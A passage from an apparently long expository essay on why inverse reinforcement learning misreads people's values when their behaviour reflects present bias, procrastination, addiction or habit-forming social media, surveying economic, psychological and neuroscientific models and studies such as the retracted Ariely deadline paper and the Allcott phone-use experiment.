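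One of their examples is a student on a three-week course who has to complete two projects. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and her present-bias factor is 1/2, so she halves any effort or reward that comes after the current week. At the start, the plan that seems to take the least effort is to rest for a week and then do one project in each of the remaining weeks. In the second week, resting now and doing both projects in the third seems to take less effort, at $1+9/2=5.5$ against $4+4/2=6$. In the third week, she drops out because the two projects take an effort of 9 and the reward is worth only 8 to her. If the teacher requires the first project by the end of week two, she completes the course.

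In another example, the economist George Akerlof spent months meaning to post a package, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren represent this situation as a graph they call a fan, a long row of days with a link from each day to the goal. Delay of this kind can be extremely wasteful. Suppose the effort needed to finish grows by 80 per cent a day, and a present-bias factor of 1/2 makes future effort look half as large. Finishing tomorrow then always seems to take 90 per cent of the effort of finishing today, so the person waits, and after ten days finishing takes 357 times the original effort. Kleinberg and Oren prove that whenever the waste grows exponentially with the size of a task, the graph must contain a large fan.

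Two of their other results matter for inferring preferences from such a path. In a task with $n$ stages, people with every possible degree of present bias follow at most about $n^2$ different paths in total. Many degrees of bias therefore produce the same path, so observing one person complete one task can at best narrow her bias down to a range. An option can also affect what a person does even if she never takes it. Someone may start the violin because she expects to become a concert player, find the necessary practice too much, and settle for playing for pleasure. She would have stopped if she couldn't play just for pleasure, but she wouldn't have started without the ambition she later gave up. An assistant that removed the options she never takes could therefore keep her from playing at all.

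Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, study how someone else could steer a present-biased person by adding or deleting links. In their example, a team lead wants an engineer to carry out a full evaluation before he deploys a system, but he prefers a shortcut that skips it. She removes the shortcut and adds a link that lets him switch to the evaluated route after his first step. He sets out on a simplified route with a total cost of 26. He would have refused the evaluated route at the outset, but after one step it looks less costly, so he takes it, at a total cost of 31. The team lead gets her evaluation by exploiting his changes of mind, which may not serve his own goal.

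Belova and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard even for some very simple graphs, though they give efficient methods for graphs that resemble trees and have few distinct path costs. These methods require knowing the person's present bias, costs and reward, which an assistant learning from behaviour would first have to infer.

### Why 173 students worked when they did

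The models so far show that present bias can produce procrastination, but not whether it explains a particular delay. Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, examined records that Zhang and Ma had collected from a psychology course. Students had to take part in at least seven hours of research studies during a 16-week semester, with plenty of studies to choose from, and could earn extra credit for up to four more hours. Chebolu and Dayan excluded students who had dropped out and grouped the remaining 173 by how their hours had accumulated. Some students finished early, some worked steadily, some worked in bursts at the beginning and end or in the middle, and some did nearly everything close to the deadline.

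They then used three kinds of model to simulate students who decide each week how much work to attempt. In the simplest model, the student discounts exponentially and is rewarded only when she receives the credit at the end of the semester. She finishes early if she doesn't discount, but if she discounts by 10 per cent a week, her best plan is to leave the work until the end. She never changes her mind, and a learner would be right to infer that she prefers to work late.

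In another model, the student breaks her plans, as in the earlier examples. She feels the reward as soon as she completes the seven hours, but discounts future effort more steeply than future rewards. At the start of the semester, her best plan is to begin in two weeks. Two weeks later, her best plan is again to begin in two weeks, so she ends up working near the deadline, contrary to her earlier intentions.

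In the remaining model, the student waits for a study that interests her, and such studies are rare. If she is patient, she holds out for one and may have to rush at the end. Discounting removes this delay, because an impatient student takes whatever study is available now. This might explain why some people who procrastinate show little discounting in other tests. It also means that the student who delays longest may be the most patient, although delay is usually taken as a sign of impatience.

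All three models can reproduce the behaviour of students who finished near the deadline, but the simulated student wants to work late in one, wants to have started earlier in another, and wants interesting work in the third. Chebolu and Dayan compared the shapes of the simulated and real curves without fitting the models to individual students, so the results show that several causes are plausible but not how common each is. Discounting probably plays some part, since Zhang and Ma found that it correlated with procrastination among the 93 students who did almost exactly the required hours.

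Chebolu and Dayan suggest experiments that could separate the causes of delay. Giving the reward immediately should remove delays due to ordinary discounting, and making every study equally dull would remove the reason to wait for a more interesting one. Larger rewards should remove the repeated changes of plan, which occur in their model only when the reward is fairly small.

More records of the same kind would not be enough to identify present bias. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person for whom the effort of doing a task varies randomly from day to day, so it may be sensible to wait for an easier day. As the deadline approaches, she has fewer chances of finding one and becomes more likely to act. Present bias produces the same pattern. They prove that if the observer knows nothing about how the effort varies, any record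 in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches is compatible with every degree of present bias, including none.

They illustrate this with two people who have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One is time-consistent, and the other is sophisticated with a present-bias factor of 0.8 and a somewhat different spread of daily costs. Their probabilities of paying differ by less than half a percentage point on every day. If they haven't paid before the last day, each has a just over 73 per cent chance of paying then.

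An observer can get a definite answer by assuming a particular shape for the distribution of costs, but the answer depends on the assumption. In another of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a time-consistent person has five days to act, and an analyst knows the exact probabilities of her acting and the mean and variance of her payoffs. If the analyst wrongly assumes a normal distribution, the estimated present-bias factor is 0.82. With the extreme-value distribution, from which econometricians derive the softmax formula, it is about 0.56, which would make her a severe procrastinator. Asking her each day what she would pay to have someone else deal with the task would help, but in this example the analyst learns little from five days of answers. Twenty days of answers can be enough to identify the present bias of a sophisticated person if the analyst already knows her long-run discount rate.

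### Other reasons for putting things off

Surveys of students also find that they put off tasks they dislike or fear failing at. A learner can easily mistake dislike of a task for indifference to its result. The learner watching Alice was given a value of 1 for how unpleasant she finds a day's work. If she finds writing much more unpleasant than that, a long delay may mean that she wants the finished paper but hates the writing, and she might welcome help with it. Fear of failure could mislead a learner even more, because it may be greatest when the result matters most, and the longer a fearful person waits, the less she will seem to care. Chebolu and Dayan's students had easy tasks, so their records are a poor guide to the effect of fear, which the two researchers expect to matter more for a difficult exam or a public talk.

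Uncertainty can cause delay without any conflict between what a person wants now and later. She may overestimate how fast she works, start too late and miss a deadline she intended to meet. She may also doubt that the reward will come. Chan and Toyoizumi (2025), in *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices*, model people who imagine at each step that a promised reward might fall through. A constant risk alone would make them discount exponentially, but adding a strong aversion to disappointment makes their preferences reverse over time, much as under hyperbolic discounting. Someone who delays because of uncertainty needs better information about the task or a more reliable promise.

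The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2010), in *Procrastination*, lists several good reasons to put something off: a better opportunity today, a freer week ahead, a distraction to deal with first, or the wish to leave too little time for perfectionism. But these reasons also serve as excuses. People regularly expect to be less busy in the future, for example, although they have been wrong about this many times. A smoker can adopt the clear rule of never smoking, but nobody can follow a rule of never putting anything off, so people have to judge each delay afresh, at the moment when delay is most attractive.

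Ainslie nevertheless thinks that hyperbolic discounting underlies procrastination, and cites an experiment in which rats could avoid a five-second shock by accepting a half-second shock a little earlier. They rarely accepted the short shock when it would come immediately, but when it was 20 to 60 seconds away, they accepted it in 50 to 95 per cent of trials. The experiment shows that a preference for postponing something unpleasant can appear without excuses or fear of failure, but not how much of a student's delay it causes.

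### Deadlines people set for themselves

A deadline with a penalty is a commitment device, and Hyndman and Bisin's theory predicts that sophisticated people will often set one for themselves. For two decades the best-known evidence was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002). In its main experiment, sixty participants had three weeks to proofread three texts. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost a dollar for each day they were late. Some had evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own, and some had only the final date. According to the paper, many people set themselves earlier deadlines and did better as a result, though not as well as those with evenly spaced deadlines. People with evenly spaced deadlines found an average of 136 errors, against 71 for people with only the final date.

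These results are no longer usable. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 participants and twice the pay and penalties. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, and on average they spread them over the three weeks. But the type of deadline had no detectable effect on how many errors participants found, how late they submitted their work or how much they earned. Fewer than half of all participants submitted all three texts. A nearly identical experiment with 120 people a year earlier had given the same result. Hyndman and Bisin did not have the original instructions. Their samples were large enough to detect effects of the size reported in 2002, but could have missed a small benefit.

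The replication led Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons, who investigate suspect data, to examine the original files. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026) reports that 18 of the 20 people with only a final deadline had exactly the same scores on all three texts as another participant. Participants' scores on one text were also almost unrelated to their scores on the next, whereas in the replication they were very strongly correlated. The researchers concluded that tampering or fabrication had produced the results. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026) reports that in the original paper's other main study, of students on a management course, 13 final grades did not follow from the students' coursework grades, and 12 of the 13 discrepancies favoured the original paper's hypothesis.

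Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it on 2 September 2026, as Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering* (2026). In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged serious anomalies and wrote that his records and memory were not enough to explain them.

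Independent experiments had already cast doubt on the benefits of deadlines. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2010), in *Field and Online Experiments on Procrastination and Willpower*, found that regular deadlines neither reduced procrastination nor helped people complete a long task. Participants earned $95 if they studied for 75 hours in five weeks. Over 60 per cent of those without intermediate deadlines succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent of those with weekly ones. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found that demand for self-imposed deadlines was strong among students, but the deadlines did not increase the number who finished their tasks. Present bias was widespread, but the students who had it procrastinated only when they had a single task and controlled themselves when tasks were repeated.

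Deadlines can fail for reasons that the three-week course example leaves out, because its costs are fixed and the student knows them. In real life, a deadline prevents people from waiting for a day when the work would be easier. Bisin and Hyndman think their students put off work until shortly before each deadline and then ran out of time because they had misjudged how hard the work was. An assistant that knew only that someone was procrastinating would therefore have little reason to impose deadlines on her.

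Wertenbroch points out that there is still evidence that people want deadlines, although the retraction removed the evidence that deadlines work. The demand is more informative to a learner, because it is evidence of what someone wants even if the penalty doesn't help her. As with the gym contracts, though, some participants may accept deadlines only to please the researchers, and others may be sure of meeting them anyway. Still, if Alice had set herself a deadline on day 1, with a penalty for lateness, and then missed it, the learner would have had some evidence well before day 9 that she cared about the paper.

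## A smoker who wishes to quit: addiction

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would carry on smoking even if there were a treatment that worked for everyone. He may be in denial about the damage to his health, or believe that he would start again whatever he did. They think an assistant still shouldn't encourage his habit by, for example, offering him cigarettes at random moments, because his persistence doesn't show that he values smoking.

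Alice's record stopped being misleading when she wrote her paper on the ninth day, but Bob's may always be misleading. A learner that infers that he values smoking will correctly predict that he buys cigarettes, stands in the rain to smoke them and turns down treatment. A learner that infers a powerful addiction to something he doesn't value will predict much the same, so improving the first learner's predictions can't correct its mistake about his values. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard IRL would miss Bob's values even if it observed him in an endless series of randomly varied situations. People choose between the two explanations using their experience of addiction and their sense of what others care about, and this knowledge is hard to write down as formal assumptions.

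Most smokers' preferences are easier to infer than Bob's, because they say they want to stop. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 68 per cent of the country's 28.8 million adult smokers wanted to quit in 2022 and 53 per cent had tried in the past year, but fewer than 9 per cent had succeeded. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) reports a similar gap for 2000, when 70 per cent wanted to quit, 41 per cent stopped for at least a day and 4.7 per cent lasted more than three months. Success is also a poor measure of how much someone wants to stop, because better-educated smokers are far more likely to succeed, although education has little to do with how many smokers want to quit or how often they try.

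### Smoking as a consistent plan

The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational. In their model, past smoking builds up a stock, $S$, which fades at a rate $\delta$. A larger stock makes life worse, through poor health for example, but it also raises the value of the next cigarette. The smoker knows all this and chooses the path that gives him the most utility over his whole life. Smoking more now leads him to smoke more later, which is their definition of potential addiction, if

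$$(\sigma+2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the rate at which he discounts the future, $\alpha_{cS}$ measures how much the stock raises the value of another cigarette, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ measures how quickly the harm from each addition increases as the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, though a patient person can also become addicted if past use raises the value of present use enough.

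A simplified example shows what this implies for quitting. Suppose a month is worth 10 to someone without the habit. To an established smoker, it is worth 6 if he smokes and 2 if he abstains. After ten months without cigarettes the habit is gone, and a month is worth 10 again. Quitting leaves him 4 a month worse off for ten months and 4 a month better off from then on. If he discounts exponentially by 8 per cent a month, quitting is worth −6.6 and he keeps smoking. If he discounts by 5 per cent, it is worth 15.8 and he stops at once.

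A learner that adopted this theory would conclude from Bob's history that he prefers to smoke. It could still accept that he is unhappy. Becker and Murphy note that people often become addicted after a divorce or the loss of a job, but argue that these people would be even unhappier if someone kept the drug from them. They compare smokers who "want to but cannot" quit with single people who say the same about marrying. In their view, both will act once they find a way that brings enough long-term benefit to justify the short-term loss, and their failed attempts are part of the search. An assistant with this view would look for easier ways for Bob to quit but would not otherwise interfere with his smoking. If he turned down an easy and effective treatment, it would conclude that he is content to smoke.

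The main evidence for the theory is that smokers respond to prices and to news of future harm. Becker and Murphy put the long-run price elasticity of cigarettes at about 0.6, which means that a lasting price rise of 10 per cent would cut consumption by about 6 per cent. The World Health Organization's more recent rule of thumb for rich countries is about 4 per cent. Becker and Murphy also cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per head was down by 34 per cent eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. This evidence shows that many smokers take the future into account, but not that they carry out their plans.

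Later studies looked for a more specific sign of rational addiction, that people smoke less this year if the price will rise next year, and many found it. But in 2004 the economists Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the usual statistical test to other goods and found that milk also appeared addictive.

### The same smoker with present bias

Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), designed a better test. US states often pass a cigarette tax some months before it takes effect, so smokers can know about a price rise before they have to pay it. US birth certificates record how much the mother smokes, and about four million births a year provided monthly figures for most states. Mothers smoked less after a state had passed a tax rise but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in the same months because people stocked up, so a study of sales alone would have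 missed the drop in smoking.

These smokers were looking ahead, as Becker and Murphy had predicted. Gruber and Köszegi then added present bias to the rational model and found that the modified model still predicts that smokers respond to future prices. They could not distinguish between the two versions with their data.

If the man who discounts by 5 per cent a month also has a present-bias factor of 0.75, the average that Cheung and colleagues found for rewards other than money, quitting today is worth 10.8 to him and quitting next month 11.3, so he decides to quit next month. If he is naive, he decides the same thing every month and never quits. His record is then identical to that of the time-consistent man who discounts by 8 per cent, although, unlike that man, he has wanted to be a non-smoker all along. A learner that allowed for present bias would have to consider both explanations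 of Bob's behaviour, and his purchases would provide no evidence for one over the other.

The two versions lead to very different policies. If smokers are rational, a tax on cigarettes should cover only the harm they do to other people. Gruber and Köszegi also count the harm that a present-biased smoker does to himself, which they put at about $30 a pack, roughly a hundred times the estimated harm to others. Even modest time inconsistency then justifies a tax at least a dollar a pack higher. They reach this result by assuming that the smoker's long-run preferences are the ones that count, which no data on smoking could establish.

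Evidence other than sales records favours the view that smokers are inconsistent in some way. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 per cent of that group had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 per cent of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72 per cent of those who expected to continue. The heavy smokers' forecasts did not predict who would quit, although they may have underestimated how addictive nicotine is rather than how impatient they would be. Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan reported in 2005 that people who were likely to smoke, in both the United States and Canada, described themselves as happier when cigarette taxes rose, whereas a higher tax should make a time-consistent smoker less happy.

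### Smokers who put up their own money

Gruber and Köszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make going without cigarettes less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking less attractive. A rational addict might buy nicotine patches but would not want a self-control device. Yet some smokers use such devices, including participants in one study who tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above a daily limit.

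In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a commitment contract for smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered the smokers an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. They then took a urine test, and anyone who failed lost the whole deposit to charity. Eleven per cent accepted the offer. Smokers who were offered the account, whether or not they accepted, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test after a year. Assuming the offer had no effect on people who declined it, it raised the pass rate of those who accepted by nearly 30 percentage points.

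Most smokers don't want such a contract. In a trial that Scott Halpern and colleagues reported in 2015, employees of an American pharmacy chain and their friends and relatives could earn about $800 by quitting. Ninety per cent took part when the whole sum was a reward, but only 14 per cent did when $150 of it had to be their own money. Six months later, 16 per cent of the people offered rewards had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10 per cent of those offered the deposit scheme and 6 per cent of those who received ordinary help.

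A refusal is as hard to interpret here as it was with the savings accounts, and Bob has another reason to refuse. He believes he would relapse anyway, so the deposit would look to him like a fine for something he can't prevent. If he is right, refusing is sensible and doesn't show whether he values smoking.

### Cigarettes smoked by mistake

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) allows for the possibility that a smoker cannot prevent a relapse. At any moment, a person in the model is in either a cold mode, in which he chooses what he most prefers, or a hot mode, in which he uses the drug regardless of his preferences. Past use makes the hot mode more likely, as do cues such as the sight of a bar where he used to smoke. He knows this and plans around it, perhaps by staying at home or entering a clinic.

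The model draws on neuroscience. The brain has a fast, simple system that learns from experience how much pleasure to expect in a given situation. Bernheim and Rangel argue that addictive drugs act on this system directly, as well as through the pleasure they give, so familiar cues come to trigger a greatly exaggerated forecast of pleasure. Slower reasoning can override the resulting impulse but cannot correct the forecast. They cite an addict who rushed out to find heroin while aware that doing so was disastrous.

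If cues put Bob into the hot mode on eight evenings out of ten, he will smoke on at least eight, however much he would rather not. The noise model cannot account for this. A learner that adopted Bernheim and Rangel's model would disregard Bob's choices in the hot mode and infer his preferences from his other choices. If he smokes whenever he is in a bar but decides over breakfast to spend the evening at the cinema, the decision at breakfast is better evidence of what he prefers. He may still want some of his cigarettes, since people also smoke in the cold mode.

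However, the learner can't observe which mode Bob is in. It could look for smoking that follows cues, but Bob may really enjoy a cigarette more with a drink, in which case smoking in bars is an ordinary preference. Preparations that Bob makes in advance are harder to explain this way. Bernheim and Rangel point to people who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, and to others who admit themselves to locked clinics because they expect cravings and want to control how they respond.

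A smoker in the hot mode pays whatever the price is, so a higher price takes his money without preventing the mistake. Bernheim and Rangel therefore find that taxes on addictive substances can do more harm than good, even when people consume too much. They put more weight on removing cues, for instance by limiting advertising. An assistant that fined Bob for each cigarette might help him if he has present bias and knows it, but would only make him poorer if he smokes by mistake in response to cues.

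### Wanting without liking

In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addiction increases how much people want a drug without increasing how much they like it. Their 2024 paper, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, reviews the evidence since then. By "wanting" they mean the pull of a reward and its cues on behaviour, which depends on dopamine. By "liking" they mean the pleasure of the reward itself, which does not depend on dopamine. In vulnerable people, repeated use makes the dopamine system more reactive to the drug's cues, and this change can last for years after they quit.

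The theory began with a surprising finding about rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. They never ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they made the same expressions of enjoyment as other rats. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, also give chocolate milkshakes normal ratings.

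One experiment with cocaine users poses an especially difficult problem for reward learning. The users could press either of two buttons, one delivering salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they repeatedly chose the cocaine. A learner that saw only the presses would infer a preference for the cocaine button and would predict the next press better than the users could.

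If Robinson and Berridge are right, IRL applied to an addicted person measures wanting, because wanting drives the choices. The learner would need separate evidence of liking, such as Bob's ratings of each cigarette as he smokes it. Even those ratings wouldn't show whether he wishes to quit, since people who enjoy every cigarette can still wish to. Wanting also comes and goes. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they will soon be able to smoke. A learner that observed Bob only on flights would infer that he had little interest in cigarettes.

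On the older view that addicted people take drugs to escape withdrawal, Bob wants relief, and a nicotine patch might serve him as well as a cigarette. This view doesn't easily explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Another view is that smoking is an automatic habit that expresses no desire. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a smoke. He had just eaten one, and the visitor pointed out that he was smoking. Habit may well explain a cigarette lit without thinking, but it can't explain the ingenuity with which addicted people find money and drugs, which Robinson and Berridge consider evidence of intense motivation.

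Recent trials of GLP-1 drugs, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, have tested whether medicine can reduce the motivation itself. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported a nine-week trial of low-dose semaglutide in 48 adults with alcohol use disorder. Those who took it drank less in a laboratory test, had fewer drinks on the days they drank and reported less craving than those on placebo, but they did not drink on fewer days. But a related drug, exenatide, did not reduce heavy drinking overall in a 26-week trial of 127 patients published in 2022, although it seemed to help those with obesity. Another, dulaglutide, made no difference to quitting in a trial of 255 smokers who also received counselling and the anti-smoking drug varenicline. After twelve weeks, 63 per cent of those on dulaglutide had stopped smoking, compared with 65 per cent on placebo.

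Suppose one of these drugs halves a man's drinking. A learner that models his choices as true preferences plus noise would infer that he now values alcohol less. But if the drug weakened only his wanting, he may value the same things as before and now act more in line with them. A fall in both craving and drinking would not show which explanation is right, because a drug that made alcohol less pleasant could also reduce both.

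### A learning signal that never fades

A mathematical account of how a drug might inflate the value of using it comes from Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). It starts from temporal-difference learning, a method in reinforcement learning that many neuroscientists also use to describe the brain. A person attaches a value $V(s)$ to each situation $s$. When he moves on to the next situation, $s'$, and receives a reward $R$, he compares the result with what he expected and adjusts the value by a fraction $\eta$ of the error, $E$:

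$$E = \gamma\,[R + V(s')] - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta E,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. As the value becomes accurate, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops. Dopamine is thought to carry the error signal. Redish assumes that an addictive drug produces an extra burst of dopamine, $D$, which learning cannot cancel:

$$E = \max\{\gamma\,[R + V(s')] - V(s) + D,\; D\}.$$

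The error can now never fall below $D$, however much the person already expects from the drug, so every use raises its value further.

Suppose a cigarette gives a pleasure of 1, the burst is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 0.1, and ignore discounting and whatever follows the cigarette. The value of an ordinary reward with the same pleasure would settle at 1. The cigarette's value reaches about 5.5 after a hundred uses and 50 after a thousand, while its pleasure is still 1. A learner that assumes Bob's choices reflect accurate values would infer that he gets 50 from each cigarette, and would correctly predict that he turns down an alternative worth 20. With Redish's model, it would instead conclude that he is pursuing a reward he never receives, and that only the pleasure of 1 belongs in his reward function.

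If a rat has learned that a light signals food, and a tone then accompanies the light, the rat learns little about the tone because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this blocking. The model predicts that blocking won't occur with addictive drugs, because if they always produce an error signal, the rat should go on learning about any new cue. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found that blocking did occur. A 2014 study of nicotine partly supported the model, finding no blocking in the rats that responded most for the drug. The simplest form of the model is therefore wrong about cocaine but may describe some heavy users of nicotine.

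There are other reasons to doubt that dopamine errors fully explain addiction. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) cites evidence that mice without dopamine still come to prefer cocaine. Redish himself had broadened his account by 2008, when he and two colleagues listed ten ways decision-making can go wrong in addiction. If several of these failures can occur in one person, a learner that corrects for a single bias will still misjudge him.

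### Disease or choice

People have long disagreed about whether addicted people can control their behaviour. Redish (2021) writes in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* that early definitions treated addiction as a lack of will and a moral failing, which led to no reliable treatments. Later definitions treated it as a disease. Defenders of the disease view, including Nora Volkow, who directed the US National Institute on Drug Abuse for many years, argue that repeated use changes the brain circuits for reward, stress and self-control, leaving people less able to act on their decision to stop.

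The psychologist Gene Heyman disputes this in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009). He accepts that drugs change the brain but argues that drug use remains voluntary, in the sense that it is influenced by its consequences. On his account, taking the drug can look like the best option when a person considers each occasion separately, even though they would be better off if they always abstained.

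Heyman's main evidence is that most people with an addiction eventually stop, many of them without treatment. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large US survey to estimate in 2011 that 84 per cent of people who become dependent on nicotine eventually recover, as do 99 per cent of those dependent on cocaine. But it takes about 26 years for half of the nicotine users to recover, compared with about five for the cocaine users.

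Contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for drug-free tests, also supports him, because rewards would make no difference if addiction removed all control. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues with 40 people dependent on cocaine, 75 per cent of those who could earn vouchers completed 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. Kevin Volpp and colleagues offered employees of General Electric up to $750 to give up smoking. About a year later, 15 per cent had quit, compared with 5 per cent of those without the offer, though the rates had fallen to 9 and 4 per cent six months after the payments ended.

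Defenders of the disease view reply that few of them have claimed that addiction removes all control. Markus Heilig and colleagues argued in 2021 that many diseases go away without treatment, and that general surveys tend to miss the most severely ill. Genetic differences also account for about half of the variation in people's risk of addiction. Robinson and Berridge take a position between the two views. They accept that many people who abuse drugs when young stop by their thirties or forties, but suggest that these people may never have developed the lasting sensitisation that makes some addictions seem compulsive.

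Both sides cite the American soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Only about 5 per cent of them were addicted again within a year of coming home, and about 12 per cent within three years. Heyman takes this as evidence that people give up drugs when their circumstances give them reason to. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans had left behind the cues that triggered their use. Becker and Murphy can explain the recovery by the end of wartime stress. The case shows that surroundings matter a great deal, but it does not establish which of these explanations is right.

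The dispute is mainly about how much control an addict has, and a learner could resolve it without finding out what Bob wants. If Heyman is right, Bob smokes voluntarily, but a series of voluntary choices can still leave him with a life he likes less than one he could have had. If Volkow is right, Bob's control is impaired, but he may still be happy to smoke. Similarly, if a smoker would quit for $750, this shows that he can respond to money, but it doesn't show that smoking is worth $750 to him.

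### Willing and unwilling addicts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt separated these questions in 1971, in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". He imagined addicts who have the same physical craving and will inevitably give in to it. They differ in their second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and he struggles against the craving because he wants the desire to abstain to prevail. The willing addict is content with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton", who has no view about which of his desires should prevail.

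If all three take the drug every day, a learner that sees only their drug use will infer the same reward function for each of them. An assistant that relied on this reward function would treat the willing addict appropriately, but not the unwilling one. The learner could tell them apart only by what they do about the craving itself. For example, the unwilling addict would take a pill that permanently removed the craving, but the willing addict would not.

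Bob fails this test because he turns down a treatment that works for everyone, just as a willing addict would. But if he refuses because he is sure he would relapse, he may be an unwilling addict with a false belief. The learner would have to find out what he expects from the treatment as well as whether he accepts it. As Evans and colleagues point out, several combinations of beliefs and preferences often fit the same few actions. Someone who could talk to Bob might convince him that the treatment lasts and then ask again. If he accepted, he would have been an unwilling addict all along, or at least have become one once he knew the facts.

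Frankfurt's distinction does not establish that the second-order desire should take priority. The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that its higher order gives it no special authority. A smoker might want to lose his craving only because his family disapproves of it. The same doubt applies to the 68 per cent of American smokers who say they want to quit. Some of them may be giving the answer they think they should. If so, a learner that took every such answer at face value would nag people who are content to smoke.

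## An app its users would rather use less: learning from engagement

Social media companies run something close to a learner that watches Bob smoke and decides whether to hand him another cigarette. They record what each user watches, predict what will keep her watching, and show it to her. Many users say they would rather spend less time on the app.

### How a feed ranks a video

The software that chooses what a user sees next is called a recommender. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how it works on a typical platform. The platform removes posts that break its rules, narrows the millions that remain to about 500 that might interest the user, gives each of these a score, and reorders the best ones for variety. Brown quotes a simplified version of the score:

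$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{value} = {}& P(\text{like}) + 3\,P(\text{comment}) + 10\,P(\text{share}) + 4\,(\text{expected viewing time})\\
& - 6\,P(\text{fake account}) - 7\,P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\,P(\text{clickbait})
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose Nina is learning Spanish, and the platform can show her a short lesson or a prank video. It predicts a 10 per cent chance that she will like the lesson, 1 per cent that she will comment and 2 per cent that she will share it, and expects her to watch for 0.3 minutes. The lesson scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 1.20 = 1.53. She is less likely to like the prank (4 per cent) or share it (1 per cent), but the platform expects her to watch it for 0.7 minutes, so it scores 2.97. A 10 per cent chance that the prank is clickbait would take off one point, leaving it at 1.97, still above the lesson.

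These predictions come mainly from what Nina and similar users have watched before, so a new user may be shown pranks because people like her couldn't stop watching them. The predictions may all be correct. If the formula is wrong, the error is in counting the 0.7 minutes as a benefit to Nina.

Brown imagines scrolling past one video and watching the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos and want more of them. Or the second video may only have caught his eye. He may then have no preference between the two, think the second a waste of time and prefer the one he skipped, or wish for something else altogether. He may have hated it. Or he may have stopped scrolling because his spouse was talking to him.

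Under the noise model, the spouse's interruptions average out, but every view of a video designed to catch the eye counts as more evidence that he wants such videos. Brown concludes that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires by design. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues, without measuring it, that systems trained to predict behaviour learn mostly from quick reactions, because these are more frequent than considered judgements and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict.

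### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the experiment that best measures unwanted use. In spring 2020, the researchers recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. The 1,933 people in the final sample each installed an app that recorded every five seconds which other app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up an average of 153 minutes a day.

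They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the offer lasted, these people used the apps for 56 minutes a day (39 per cent) less than the others, which suggests that a good part of their use was worth less than $2.50 an hour to them. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps is therefore partly a habit, which weakens when people use them less.

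Participants had learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Someone who behaved like Becker and Murphy's smoker would have started cutting down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. The participants' early reduction was only about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who take full account of habit. Yet they knew about the habit, because when asked, they correctly predicted that the effect would outlast the payments.

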